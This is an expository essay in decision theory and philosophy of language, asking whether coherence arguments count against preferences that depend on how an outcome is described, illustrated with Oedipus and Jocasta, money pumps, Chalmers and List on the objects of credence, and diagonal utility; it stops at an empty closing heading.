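# Preferences that depend on how an outcome is presented, and whether coherence arguments count against them

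## Oedipus, Jocasta and what coherence arguments ask of an agent

In decision theory, a preference is presentation-sensitive if it changes with how a thing is described, whether or not the agent knows that the descriptions refer to the same thing. The usual example comes from Sophocles' tragedy *Oedipus Rex*. The oracle at Delphi tells Oedipus, who grew up as the son of the king and queen of Corinth, that he will kill his father and marry his mother. He leaves Corinth for good, reaches Thebes, rids the city of the Sphinx, and is rewarded with the throne and marriage to the widowed queen, Jocasta. She is his mother, who had given him up as an infant to die on a mountainside. So Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta and wants very badly not to marry his mother, although they are the same woman.

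Whether anything is wrong with these preferences depends on what counts as the same outcome. If outcomes are the same whenever they involve the same people doing the same things, then marrying Jocasta and marrying his mother are a single outcome, which Oedipus ranks both above and below staying single. No ordering allows that, so he looks incoherent, although all he lacks is a fact about his own birth. If outcomes are different whenever their descriptions differ, he has a consistent ordering, with marriage to Jocasta at the top, staying single in the middle and marriage to his mother at the bottom. But then anyone with contradictory preferences could make them consistent by adding a few words to the description of one outcome. Gustafsson makes the general point in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that if there is no limit on how finely outcomes may be divided, any sequence of choices is compatible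 with rationality. An individuation principle, a rule for when two descriptions count as describing one outcome, has to set that limit.

This dilemma affects coherence arguments in general, which are arguments that an agent who violates some axiom of rational preference will do worse by its own standards, at least in some possible situation. If we distinguish outcomes by the people in them, these arguments seem to count against Oedipus because he doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother. If we distinguish outcomes by how they are described, the arguments count against almost no one.

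### Preferences, outcomes and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or more worthy of choice than B. Many economists mean only a disposition to choose A over B. In their sense, an observer who identified options by the people involved would record that Oedipus chose to marry his mother rather than stay single. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and what explains Oedipus's choice is a judgement about Jocasta, whom he did not know to be his mother.

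Agents rarely know exactly what their choices will lead to, so the theory also needs states, outcomes and credences. A state is a way the world might be, which the agent does not control and may not know. An outcome is what an act leads to in a given state, and it is the item to which the agent assigns a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Mahtani (2017), in *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1*, illustrates all of this with a decision of her own, whether to take driving lessons. She supposes a credence of 0.8 that she has the natural ability to learn and 0.2 that she lacks it. Being short of money but able to drive is worth 100, being short of money and still unable to drive is worth 0, and keeping the money without learning is worth 40. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible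 outcomes, each weighted by the credence in the state that produces it. In the notation of Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*:

EU(A) = U(O₁) · Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ) · Cr(Sₙ)

Lessons have an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, while doing without gives a certain 40, so an agent who maximises expected utility books them.

Oedipus's decision has the same shape, except that the thing he does not know is who somebody is.

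| | Jocasta is not his mother | Jocasta is his mother |
|---|---|---|
| Marry Jocasta | 100 | −1000 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

If Oedipus's credence that Jocasta is his mother is 0.01, marrying her has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1000) = 99 − 10 = 89, and he should marry her. At a credence of p, the expected utility is 100 − 1100p, which is zero when p is 1/11, or about 0.09. Above that he should decline. At a credence of 0.2, for example, the expected utility is −120. The 0.01 is a stipulation, but zero would be hard to justify, because a drunk at a banquet in Corinth had told Oedipus that he was not his father's son, and the oracle did not answer his question about who his parents were.

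The utilities are less arbitrary than they look, because they record how Oedipus would gamble. They have no natural zero or unit, so one could multiply them all by four and add one without changing any decision. Under the method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, the figures mean that he is indifferent between declining and a lottery with a 10/11 chance of marrying Jocasta when she is not his mother and a 1/11 chance of marrying her when she is.

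In this table the contradiction disappears because "marry Jocasta" names an act, and "marriage to my mother" names an outcome of that act in one of the two states. Oedipus's wish to marry Jocasta is a preference between acts, given what he believes, while his horror of marrying his mother is a very low utility for one outcome. An agent can sensibly choose an act that has a small chance of leading to an outcome it dreads. For example, people cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill despite a small chance of being killed by a car.

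### Four axioms and a money pump

Why should anyone maximise expected utility? The best-known answer goes by way of four axioms on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if it ranks A at least as high as B, it still does so after mixing each, in the same proportion, with a third option C.
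- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, in the sense that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This representation theorem doesn't explain why an agent should obey the axioms, so philosophers offer coherence arguments for obeying them. Some of these arguments concern beliefs and use a Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose money in every state considered. The simplest argument about preferences uses a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for what it could have kept for free.

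Gustafsson's opening example is set in a dean's office in 1955. A scholar holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The scholar prefers A to B and B to C because each offers more prestige for only slightly less salary, but prefers C to A because C pays so much more. The dean then makes three offers.

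1. For $20, the scholar may swap A for C, and does.
2. For another $20, the scholar may swap C for B, and does.
3. For another $20, the scholar may swap B for A, and does.

The scholar now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

This version works only against someone who treats every trade as the last. Suppose for simplicity that only the third swap carries a fee and that the scholar knows the dean's whole plan. The scholar can then reason backwards. At the third offer, the scholar will want to pay to swap B for A, so accepting the second swap means ending up with A minus the fee. The scholar prefers C to that, and so takes C at the first offer, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

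Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the matter and let the scholar keep A for a small fee. If the scholar refuses, the dean offers B in place of A. If the scholar refuses again, the dean offers C, and a third refusal leaves the scholar with A and no fee to pay. Working backwards, the scholar would take C over A at the last offer. The middle offer is then a choice between B and C, and the scholar would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus the fee, and if the fee is small enough, the scholar pays it, despite knowing all along that three refusals would have kept A for free. Schwarz gives a similar repair with pennies and adds that the money is incidental, since the point is that the agent ends up with something strictly worse than it could have had by choosing differently.

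The argument requires this foreknowledge because, as Gustafsson observes, losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. Oedipus could lose to the shepherd in Thebes, who knows more than he does, without being irrational. Given that condition, Gustafsson finds money-pump arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity. Completeness remains the most disputed of the first three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory notes that many philosophers think rationality constrains the comparisons an agent makes but does not require the agent to make every comparison.

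The coherence argument also requires the scholar to recognise that the contract at the end is the contract from the beginning. This condition is easy to overlook in the story of the dean, because recognising a sheet of paper marked "A" takes no effort. Oedipus prefers marrying Jocasta to staying single, and staying single to marrying his mother. If we count outcomes by the person he marries, these preferences form an even smaller cycle than the scholar's, but Oedipus is unaware of it because he doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother.

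### One person under two names

Philosophers of language have studied this kind of ignorance since Gottlob Frege's 1892 essay on sense and reference. Their standard example is Lois Lane, who does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman, the hero she admires. The thing that a name, description or thought picks out is its referent, and two names with the same referent, such as "Clark Kent" and "Superman", are co-referring. Lois thinks of this one man in two ways, as her colleague and as the hero, and each way is a mode of presentation.

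When two names refer to the same person, logic allows one to replace the other in any true sentence, and the result is also true. Superman is Clark Kent, so if Superman foiled a crime, Clark Kent foiled a crime. This rule seems to fail when the sentence reports a state of mind. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem*, Lois would like a date with Superman but apparently has no interest in one with Clark. An attitude is opaque when it can change in this way depending on which description of the same thing is used. Wanting to marry someone is opaque, so Oedipus can want to marry Jocasta without wanting to marry his mother. Marriage itself is not opaque, so when he marries Jocasta he marries his mother, whatever he believes.

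Lois does not seem irrational either. She accepts "Superman is strong" and denies "Clark Kent is strong", and if the names were interchangeable within her beliefs, she would believe a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* calls her cognitive state deplorable but says it would be wrong to call her irrational, because she could never discover her mistake by reflection alone. One can defend Oedipus in the same way.

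Some philosophers, following Bertrand Russell, reject the premise. They hold that a name contributes only its referent, even in a report of belief, so Lois does believe that Clark Kent is strong, although it sounds odd to say so. They usually explain her conduct by adding that she believes it under one "guise" and not under another. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, considers several ways of extending this view from belief to credence and argues that each either concedes that credence is opaque or runs into serious trouble. The dispute matters less to decision theory than it seems to, because an explanation of what Lois does has to mention both modes of presentation, whether they belong to the meaning of "believes" or to a guise alongside it.

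Mahtani also argues that the acts, states and outcomes in a decision table all stand in opaque contexts, and Oedipus's table supports this. If we relabel the row "marry Jocasta" as "marry my mother", Oedipus would value it at −1000 in both columns, because if Jocasta is not his mother then some other woman is, and marrying her would be just as bad. He would then refuse whatever his credence that Jocasta is his mother. Yet both labels refer to the same wedding. Separating acts from outcomes removed the contradiction within the table, but it returns in the choice of how to label the acts.

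### What he knows and what he cares about

The case of Oedipus mixes a question about what he knows with a question about what he wants. There are three possibilities for what he knows: he may never have considered that Jocasta is his mother, he may suspect it with a credence between 0 and 1 (the 0.01 above is a faint suspicion), or he may know it.

Graff (2003), in *Desires, Scope and Tense*, distinguishes two desires that the sentence "Harry wants to meet the mayor of Kenai" could report. Harry may want to meet "that very person", whom he may or may not know to be the mayor, or he may want to meet the mayor, "whoever that individual may turn out to be". The first is a goal about a particular thing, which concerns one individual, whatever descriptions she fits. The second is a descriptive goal. (Philosophers call these desires *de re*, "about the thing", and *de dicto*, "about what is said".)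 If an election replaced the mayor, only the descriptive goal would pass to the new one. Graff points out that the descriptive goal also depends on the date, since Harry may want to meet whoever is mayor now or whoever is mayor on the day of the meeting. The date would matter for "the queen of Thebes" but hardly matters for "my mother".

Oedipus's horror is plainly tied to the description "my mother". He stays away from Corinth because he believes that Merope, the queen who raised him, is his mother. When a messenger tells him that the king of Corinth is dead, Oedipus still fears the rest of the prophecy, that he will marry his mother. The messenger tries to calm him by revealing that Merope is not his mother, which would not comfort him if he dreaded marrying Merope in particular.

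An agent might also care about the presentation itself. Suppose Oedipus will sign a marriage contract that says "Jocasta" but not one that says "my mother", even after he learns that both contracts are for the same wedding. He believes the facts about the woman are the same in both cases, so he must be objecting to the words, or to the thought they bring to mind.

Three men each hear two proposals, "marry Jocasta" and "marry your mother". The first wants only this woman and does not care whose mother she is, so marrying her is worth 100 to him in either state. The second has the utilities in the table above. The third gives the wedding 100 under the name "Jocasta" and −1000 under the description "my mother", whether or not he believes Jocasta is his mother.

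| What he cares about | The identity has not occurred to him | He suspects it | He knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This particular woman | Accepts "Jocasta", refuses "your mother" | Accepts "Jocasta" at any credence; his answer to "your mother" depends on how sure he is | Accepts both |
| Not marrying whoever is his mother | Accepts "Jocasta", refuses "your mother" | Accepts "Jocasta" below a credence of 1/11 and declines above it; refuses "your mother" | Refuses both |
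| The presentation itself | Accepts "Jocasta", refuses "your mother" | Accepts "Jocasta", refuses "your mother" | Accepts "Jocasta", refuses "your mother" |

Before the identity occurs to them, the three men are indistinguishable. Even the man who wants only this woman refuses to marry "his mother", because he takes that to mean somebody else. So we can't infer what an agent cares about from a difference in how it responds to two co-referring descriptions unless we also know whether it knows that they co-refer. Once all three men know, their responses differ, and only the man in the bottom row responds differently to two descriptions that he knows refer to the same woman. The Oedipus of the play belongs in the middle row. He moves along it from left to right as the evidence comes in, and his goals need not change.

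Real desires are often mixed, as Oedipus's are. He presumably wants Jocasta in particular, not just any queen, but his aversion to marrying his mother is far stronger and prevails when the two conflict. Asking which facts would change an actual agent's mind can therefore be more useful than asking whether it wants the person or the description.

Someone could do that before the wedding by asking Oedipus, "And if she were your mother?" A man who cares only about this woman will say that he would marry her anyway, while a man with the utilities in the table will say that he would not. A man who minds how the outcome is presented may well say no too, because the question uses the word "mother", so identifying him takes two more questions. The questioner can ask him to suppose that Jocasta is his mother and then, under that supposition, ask whether he would marry Jocasta and whether he would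 marry his mother. Only the man who minds the presentation will answer these two questions differently.

The question must pose a supposition, and the listener must take it as one. If the prophet Tiresias asked "and if she were your mother?", it would sound like a hint. Oedipus's credence that Jocasta is his mother might then rise from 0.01 to above 1/11. If he called off the wedding as a result, it would be because he had learned something, with his utilities unchanged.

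## Choosing a model of what preferences are about

If a hint from Tiresias raises Oedipus's credence that Jocasta is his mother, he must become more confident of something other than that Jocasta is Jocasta, which he never doubted. His preferences must also be about something, and it has to fit with what his credences are about, because calculating expected utility involves multiplying credences by utilities. Philosophers have proposed four main candidates for what credences and preferences are about.

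The objects of preference could be Russellian propositions, which are built out of the things they are about. "Oedipus marries Jocasta" expresses a structure containing the man, the woman and the relation of marrying, and using another name for the woman would not change that structure. The objects could also be sets of metaphysically possible worlds. The set for this sentence contains every way things could really have been in which the sentence is true. If the objects are sets of epistemically possible scenarios, the set contains every complete way things might be, for all that reasoning alone can establish, in which the sentence is true. The objects could also be sentences themselves.

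The phrase "my mother" complicates the comparison because it is a description, which brings in motherhood as well as the woman. A second name for her helps. Homer calls Oedipus's mother Epicaste, so suppose Oedipus has heard that the woman who bore him is called Epicaste and knows nothing else about her.

| Objects of credence and preference | "I marry Jocasta" and "I marry Epicaste" | "I marry Jocasta" and "I marry my mother" |
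|---|---|---|
| Russellian propositions | One object | Two, because only "my mother" brings in motherhood |
| Sets of metaphysically possible worlds | One object | Two if another woman could have borne him, otherwise one |
| Sets of epistemically possible scenarios | Two objects | Two objects |
| Sentences | Two objects | Two objects |

Philosophers dispute whether another woman could have borne Oedipus. Saul Kripke argued that nobody could have had different parents. If he was right, Oedipus marries his mother in every possible world in which he marries Jocasta, and a theory that gives him preferences over sets of possible worlds cannot describe the Oedipus of the play, who wants to marry Jocasta but not his mother.

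### Chalmers's argument from evidence

In *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence*, Chalmers (2011) argues against referentialism about credence, the view that the things and properties a credence is about determine its object. Russellian propositions fit that view, and so do sets of possible worlds as philosophers usually assign them to sentences. His argument starts from Bayesian theory, particularly conditionalization, the rule that an agent who learns E should set its credence in H to its previous credence in H given E.

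Chalmers's *Probability and Propositions*, a 2006 draft of the paper, describes a case about Utterson, the lawyer in Stevenson's story who does not know that Dr Jekyll is Mr Hyde. One in ten people with property P have schizophrenia, as do nine in ten people with both P and another property, Q. Utterson knows these figures and knows that Jekyll has P. So his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is 0.1, and his credence conditional on Jekyll having Q is 0.9. Then he meets Hyde and sees that Hyde has Q. On a referentialist view, "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" express the same proposition, so Utterson has learned that Jekyll has Q and should raise his credence to 0.9. But he has no evidence that Jekyll is Hyde, so he has no reason to change his mind about Jekyll.

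The draft's other case is one where Bayesian reasoning works well and referentialism leaves its success unexplained. Between 1983 and 1988 someone signing as Wanda Tinasky wrote comic letters to local papers in northern California. Many people suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon. In 1998 Don Foster, a professor of English, compared the texts and found that they pointed to an obscure poet called Tom Hawkins. In Chalmers's simplified version, Foster starts with a credence of 0.5 in each man. He then finds evidence that had a probability of 0.99 if Tinasky was Hawkins and 0.01 if not, so his new credence in Hawkins should be

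(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99.

If "Tinasky is Hawkins" were the same proposition as "Hawkins is Hawkins", Foster would have been certain of it before he opened a letter, and he could have learned nothing from the comparison. Oedipus's credence in an identity likewise rises when a messenger and a shepherd answer his questions.

A referentialist can answer that Bayesian theory describes ideal reasoners, who are certain of every necessary truth, including every true identity. Utterson would then fall short of the ideal in the same way as a student who has not seen that a theorem follows from the axioms. Chalmers replies that better reasoning would not help Utterson, who could be perfectly logical and still not know the relevant identity. The ideal is also far too strong. Let "Fred" name the truth value of "it will rain in Thebes tomorrow". If it will rain, "Fred is True" is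 a necessary identity, so an agent who was certain of every true identity would know that it will rain. The same argument applies to any other statement, so the agent would know everything and have no use for probabilities.

### Guises, and what a credence function is

Another solution uses guises, which some Russellians use to explain Lois Lane's behaviour. Braun (2016) argues in *The Objects of Belief and Credence* that the Bayesian objections resemble older objections about belief, and that the old replies, suitably modified, are as plausible against the new objections as against the old ones. On this approach, Oedipus has his credences in a proposition under a guise. He is certain of one proposition about one woman under the guise he would express as "Epicaste is Epicaste", but he gives the same proposition a credence of 0.01 under the guise he would express as "Jocasta is Epicaste".

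Chalmers had considered this move. One version gives the agent a separate credence function for each guise. But evidence that arrives under one guise often bears on a belief held under another, and Bayesian theory has no rule for carrying it from one function to the next. A single function over pairs of guises and propositions avoids the problem, but it is already a nonreferential view of credence, because two pairs can differ even when they concern the same people and properties. Chalmers's *Reply to David Braun's comments on "Probability and Propositions"* adds that his own final proposal also amounts to pairs of guises and Russellian propositions, and that he and Braun differ only over what guises are. Braun leans towards something like sentences in a language of thought. Chalmers wants guises that determine sets of possibilities, because the usual rules of probability then apply. For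 example, if one set contains another, the credence in the larger set must be at least as high. *Referentialism and the Objects of Credence* (Chalmers 2016) concludes that Braun agrees with Chalmers that referentialism about credence, as Chalmers defines it, is false.

Fitts thinks none of this counts against referentialism. Fitts (2014), in *Chalmers on the Objects of Credence*, points out that referentialists who use guises already hold that whether Lois believes a proposition depends partly on its guise, so they should expect the strength of her belief to depend on the guise too. Fitts (2021), in *Can Bayesianism Solve Frege's Puzzle?*, traces the dispute to the assumption that whatever a credence function takes as input must be what the agent's belief is about. A credence function is part of a mathematical model of the agent. A modeller can define it over guise-proposition pairs, sets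 of scenarios or anything else with enough structure without implying anything about the nature of belief, such as that people believe ordered pairs.

Someone judging a coherence argument can safely accept Fitts's point, because every party to this dispute ends up applying the credence function to something finer-grained than the woman herself. The judgement depends on whether the model has enough objects to distinguish what Oedipus distinguishes. If it treats marriage to Jocasta and marriage to Epicaste as the same object from the start, the contradiction attributed to him comes from the modeller's choice of objects.

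Finer models lose some mathematical simplicity and power. Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, observes that formal models of knowledge and belief are usually coarse-grained for this reason, and so ignore differences that matter to the thinker. He adds that ordinary reports of belief may be less sensitive to such differences than they look. Chalmers allows that a referential model may be useful where different ways of thinking about one object play no central role. They play no central role for Gustafsson's scholar, who can see which contract is which, but they do for Oedipus.

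### Too many sentences, and too few

List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, uses two pairs of sentences to show why it is difficult to treat sentences as the objects of credence. George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair, and someone who doesn't know this may rationally give different credences to "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer". It would not be rational to give different credences to "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author". The sentences in each pair are distinct, so a theory about bare sentences needs a further rule to distinguish the first pair from the second, and List thinks it is hard to state one without technical problems.

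Some thoughts also have no sentence that expresses them. Chalmers imagines a man in a hall of mirrors who seems to see hundreds of red balls and knows there are only three. He attends to a ball in a mirror on his left and one in a mirror on his right, and wonders, without speaking, whether they are the same ball. His credence should be about one-third, but he has no names for the balls. Replacing names with descriptions doesn't work well either, for a reason Chalmers takes from Kripke. If "Jocasta" meant "the widow of Laius" to Oedipus, no evidence could persuade him that Jocasta had never been married to Laius, but surely some could.

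Chalmers's own objects are sets of scenarios. A scenario is usually a centred world, which is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it. Chalmers uses the example of Zaphod Beeblebrox, president of a galaxy in a perfectly symmetrical universe, to show why the mark is needed. A screen shows Zaphod everything that happens, including his exact double's actions in the other galaxy. He knows every objective fact but still has a credence of only 0.5 that he is the twin he pointed to first. Such a screen would help Oedipus more, because he could look for the man who answered the Sphinx.

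Chalmers matches scenarios to a sentence by asking how confident the speaker should be in the sentence on accepting a full description of a scenario. The description leaves out ordinary names such as "Jocasta" and includes which person in the scenario the speaker is. The sentence's primary intension is the set of scenarios for which that confidence is 1. Suppose Oedipus accepted a description in which the widowed queen he is courting gave birth to him and gave him up, and he grew up in Corinth. He would be certain that Jocasta is Epicaste. If he accepted one in which the queen of Corinth gave birth to him, he would be certain that Jocasta is not Epicaste. So "Jocasta is Epicaste" is true in some scenarios and false in others, while "Epicaste is Epicaste" is true in all of them.

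Mahtani (2024), in *The objects of credence*, agrees that people have credences about objects only under designators, that is, under names or descriptions, but she finds difficulties with each way of building this into the formal framework. Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, quotes her main worries about primary intensions. Two people may connect the same sentence with different scenarios, and it is then hard to say whether they have credences in the same thing. If Tom defers to Tess as an expert, he may be matching his credence in one object to her credence in another. The scenarios one person connects with a sentence may also change over time, which causes problems for conditionalization. These worries concern comparisons between people or between times, so the model is still usable for a single agent at a single moment. That is enough to ask whether Oedipus's preferences are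 consistent before he learns who Jocasta is.

### Worlds made of what the agent has not ruled out

List builds worlds from what a particular agent treats as open, then defines an ordinary probability function over them. This does not require settling what is metaphysically possible or what pure reasoning could establish.

The model is built from a set of "sentences", which may be English sentences, strings of symbols or numbers, as long as each has a negation. The set can be small. For Oedipus, three sentences and their negations are enough: "Jocasta is my mother", "I marry Jocasta" and "I marry my mother".

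The modeller then says which collections of these sentences are tenable, meaning roughly that the agent cannot, or cannot yet, see anything inconsistent in them. List imposes four conditions:

- No sentence is tenable together with its own negation.
- Every part of a tenable collection is tenable.
- The empty collection is tenable.
- Every tenable collection belongs to some larger or equal tenable collection that takes a side on every sentence.

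An easy way to meet all four is to list every collection that contains exactly one member of each sentence-negation pair, decide which of these are tenable, and count all their parts as tenable too. Three sentences give eight complete collections. Oedipus can see that if Jocasta is his mother, he marries both or neither, which excludes two. He intends to have only one wife, so if they are different women he cannot marry both, which excludes a third. The table lists the remaining five with the utilities of the Oedipus in the play.

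| World | Jocasta is my mother | I marry Jocasta | I marry my mother | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes | −1000 |
| w₂ | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| w₃ | No | Yes | No | 100 |
| w₄ | No | No | Yes | −1000 |
| w₅ | No | No | No | 0 |

These maximal tenable collections serve as the model's worlds, and List identifies them with what Richard Pettigrew calls personally possible worlds. The model includes the worlds in which Jocasta is not Oedipus's mother (w₃, w₄ and w₅) only because Oedipus has not ruled them out. If Kripke is right that a person could not have had different parents, these worlds are metaphysically impossible, but the construction still works.

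A proposition is now a set of these worlds, and each sentence expresses the set of worlds that contain it. "I marry Jocasta" expresses {w₁, w₃}, and "I marry my mother" expresses {w₁, w₄}. The credence function only has to satisfy the usual axioms: the set of all worlds gets 1, and if two propositions share no world, the credence in their union is the sum of their credences. Oedipus can therefore have different credences in two sentences about the same wedding without violating these axioms.

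The model reproduces the earlier calculation. On the supposition that Oedipus marries Jocasta, his credence is 0.01 in w₁ and 0.99 in w₃, and the expected utility is 89. The model also resolves the problem of whether to label the act "marry Jocasta" or "marry my mother". On the supposition that he marries his mother, only w₁ and w₄ remain, and each is worth −1000. The two labels pick out the same wedding if w₁ is the actual world, but Oedipus thinks that very unlikely, so he has good reason to value them differently.

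The same five worlds can be used to model a man who wants this particular woman, no matter whose mother she is. He differs from Oedipus only in giving w₁ a utility of 100. The man who objects to the wording is harder to model. Once he has ruled out the worlds in which Jocasta is not his mother, only w₁ and w₂ remain, and both sentences about marriage express {w₁}. No assignment of utilities to those worlds can therefore make him prefer one sentence to the other. A modeller would have to either add sentences about the wording, such as "the contract says 'Jocasta'", or treat a collection of sentences as tenable even though the man can see that it is inconsistent. If the modeller adds sentences, they would need an individuation principle, such as John Broome's, to decide whether those sentences mark a difference between outcomes.

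List considers the objection that his account makes possibility too subjective, because if everyone has private possibilities, we seem unable to say that one person recognises more of them than another. He answers that we can hold the sentences fixed and compare which collections of them each person's standard of tenability allows. One standard is at least as permissive as another if it allows every collection that the other allows. Tiresias, who knows the truth, has only the worlds w₁ and w₂, and both are among Oedipus's five, so Oedipus's standard is more permissive. If neither person's standard includes the other's, the modeller can pool their worlds to describe a conversation between them. Learning can also shrink a person's set of worlds, as the shepherd's testimony shrinks Oedipus's.

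A more serious worry, I suspect many readers will feel, is that the construction permits too much.

The four conditions put almost no limit on what a modeller may count as tenable. A modeller could make nearly any agent coherent by assuming that it fails to recognise enough facts, such as that writers are authors. So the modeller needs evidence of what the agent has ruled out, and that evidence must not come from the preferences being examined. Such evidence is easy to find for Oedipus, because the play shows what people have and haven't told him.

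### The diagonal

List leaves the modeller to decide which sentences go together. Fusco extends decision theory using a method from Robert Stalnaker's 1978 paper "Assertion" for working out what a sentence conveys to someone who is unsure what its words refer to.

The method relies on the fact that the truth of a sentence depends on the world in two ways. The world determines what the words refer to, and whether what they say about those things is true. Suppose Oedipus is going to marry Jocasta, and he considers two states possible, one in which Jocasta bore him and one in which Merope did. He uses "Epicaste" for the woman who bore him. In this matrix for the sentence "Oedipus marries Epicaste", the rows fix whom the name refers to, and the columns give the state in which we evaluate the resulting claim.

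| | Evaluated where Jocasta bore him | Evaluated where Merope bore him |
|---|---|---|
| Jocasta bore him, so "Epicaste" refers to Jocasta | **True** | True |
| Merope bore him, so "Epicaste" refers to Merope | False | **False** |

Each row is a proposition about a particular woman. The claim about Jocasta is true in both states, since Oedipus marries her in both, and the claim about Merope is false in both. Neither claim would help him find out which state he is in. The bold entries form the diagonal, which pairs each state with what the name "Epicaste" refers to in that state. The diagonal proposition is true if Jocasta bore him and false if Merope did. If an honest messenger tells Oedipus "you are marrying Epicaste", he should learn the diagonal proposition and so rule out the state in which Merope bore him.

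Fusco proposes that utility should work the same way, so that the value of a sentence for a rational agent is the value of its diagonal. To apply this to "I marry Epicaste", we enter in each cell of the matrix what marrying the woman in that row would be worth to Oedipus in that column. Suppose that if Merope were not his mother, marrying her would be no better or worse than staying single.

| | Where Jocasta bore him | Where Merope bore him |
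|---|---|---|
| "Epicaste" refers to Jocasta | **−1000** | 100 |
| "Epicaste" refers to Merope | 0 | **−1000** |

The diagonal is −1000 throughout, which matches his horror of marrying Epicaste, whoever she turns out to be. Suppose we ignored the diagonal and used the row for the woman the name actually picks out. With his credence of 0.01 that Jocasta bore him, marrying Epicaste would have an expected utility of 0.01 × (−1000) + 0.99 × 100 = 89. We would then advise him to accept an offer he rightly dreads, based on a fact about the name that he does not know.

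### How the wrong description makes switching look good

In the two-envelope problem, a poor choice of description leads to bad advice even though nobody has mistaken one person for another. In the finite version that Fusco takes from Mahtani's book, there are two envelopes, each containing a cheque, and you know only that one cheque is for twice as much as the other. You pick an envelope at random and then have to decide whether to keep it or switch.

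Call the amount in your envelope M. If you keep it, you get M. If you switch, there is a 0.5 chance of getting twice as much and a 0.5 chance of getting half as much, so the expected value of switching is

0.5 × 2M + 0.5 × 0.5M = 1.25M.

It seems you should switch. But if N is the amount in the other envelope, the same reasoning gives 1.25N for keeping your envelope and N for switching, so it seems you should keep your envelope.

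Suppose that the cheques are for $100 and $200. If you hold the smaller one, M is $100, and switching gets you 2M, or $200. If you hold the larger one, M is $200, and switching gets you half of M, or $100. Each entry is correct in its own state. The mistake comes in adding them up as if M were the same amount in both. If we describe the outcomes in terms of x, the smaller amount, the advantage disappears:

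Keep: 0.5 × x + 0.5 × 2x = 1.5x

Switch: 0.5 × 2x + 0.5 × x = 1.5x

Fusco reaches this equality using the diagonal, reading M as "the envelope I actually have" and evaluating it in each state according to which envelope that is. Schwitzgebel and Dever's *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula* gives a diagnosis that doesn't need philosophy of language. A variable in an expectation formula must have the same expected value in every event that the formula distinguishes. M violates this constraint because you should expect it to be larger given that you hold the larger cheque.

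Philosophers have turned this kind of diagnosis into rules for writing decision tables. Horgan requires "epistemically rigid" designators for outcomes, roughly, terms that pick out the same thing in every possibility the agent considers open. Mahtani's refinement, as Fusco quotes it, is that a table should designate an outcome so that the agent's expectation of its value is the same under each event. Fusco worries that Horgan's version bans too much. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman wakes in a laboratory without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. "Today" is not epistemically rigid for her, but it would be strange to forbid her to think about what day today is.

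The two rules disagree about Oedipus. If we apply Horgan's rule beyond sums of money, it excludes "marriage to my mother", the outcome Oedipus cares about most, because he does not know whom the phrase picks out. Mahtani's rule allows it, since he expects −1000 from it in either state. Her rule instead excludes "marriage to Jocasta", which is worth 100 in one state and −1000 in the other. This seems the better result, because someone who offers Oedipus "marriage to Jocasta" in a trade has not told him enough to put a single value on what he will get.

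### The same two patients under different names

Descriptions can also change what seems best for a group. The ex ante Pareto principle, which is important in welfare economics, rules out a policy if some alternative gives everyone prospects at least as good and gives someone better ones. In Mahtani (2020), *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor called Penelope has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either of them, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. Penelope knows that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones will come later, but has no idea which of them is Alice. If she gives the dose to whoever came first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected 5, against 4 each if she splits it, so the principle rules out splitting it. But if the same two women are identified by surname, giving the dose to whoever came first gives Ms Smith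 10 and Ms Jones 0, against 4 each from splitting it, so the principle rules out neither policy.

Mahtani shows that any uncertainty will generate rival names, not just the uncertainty in hospitals with poor records. If a coin has rolled under the sofa, Penelope can define one description that fits Alice if it landed heads and Belinda if it landed tails, and a second that fits the other woman. Mahtani's remedy is to call a policy superior only if it is superior under every set of designators that the decision-maker knows to pick out each person exactly once. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, replies that the principle could then no longer support fair lotteries. Suppose that half a dose does almost no good, so that tossing a coin for the whole dose gives both patients much better prospects than splitting it. Call whoever wins the toss Ms Lucky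 and whoever loses it Ms Unlucky. Ms Unlucky is certain to get nothing from the toss and would get a tiny benefit from splitting, so the toss is no longer superior under every set of names. Bovens thinks that a new pair of names shouldn't make that difference. Mahtani allows contrived names on the grounds that picking out a privileged set would itself be a moral choice. Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk argued in 2025 that a different solution rescues the principle, and that the damage to welfare economics would be limited even without a solution.

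## Deciding when two descriptions count as two outcomes

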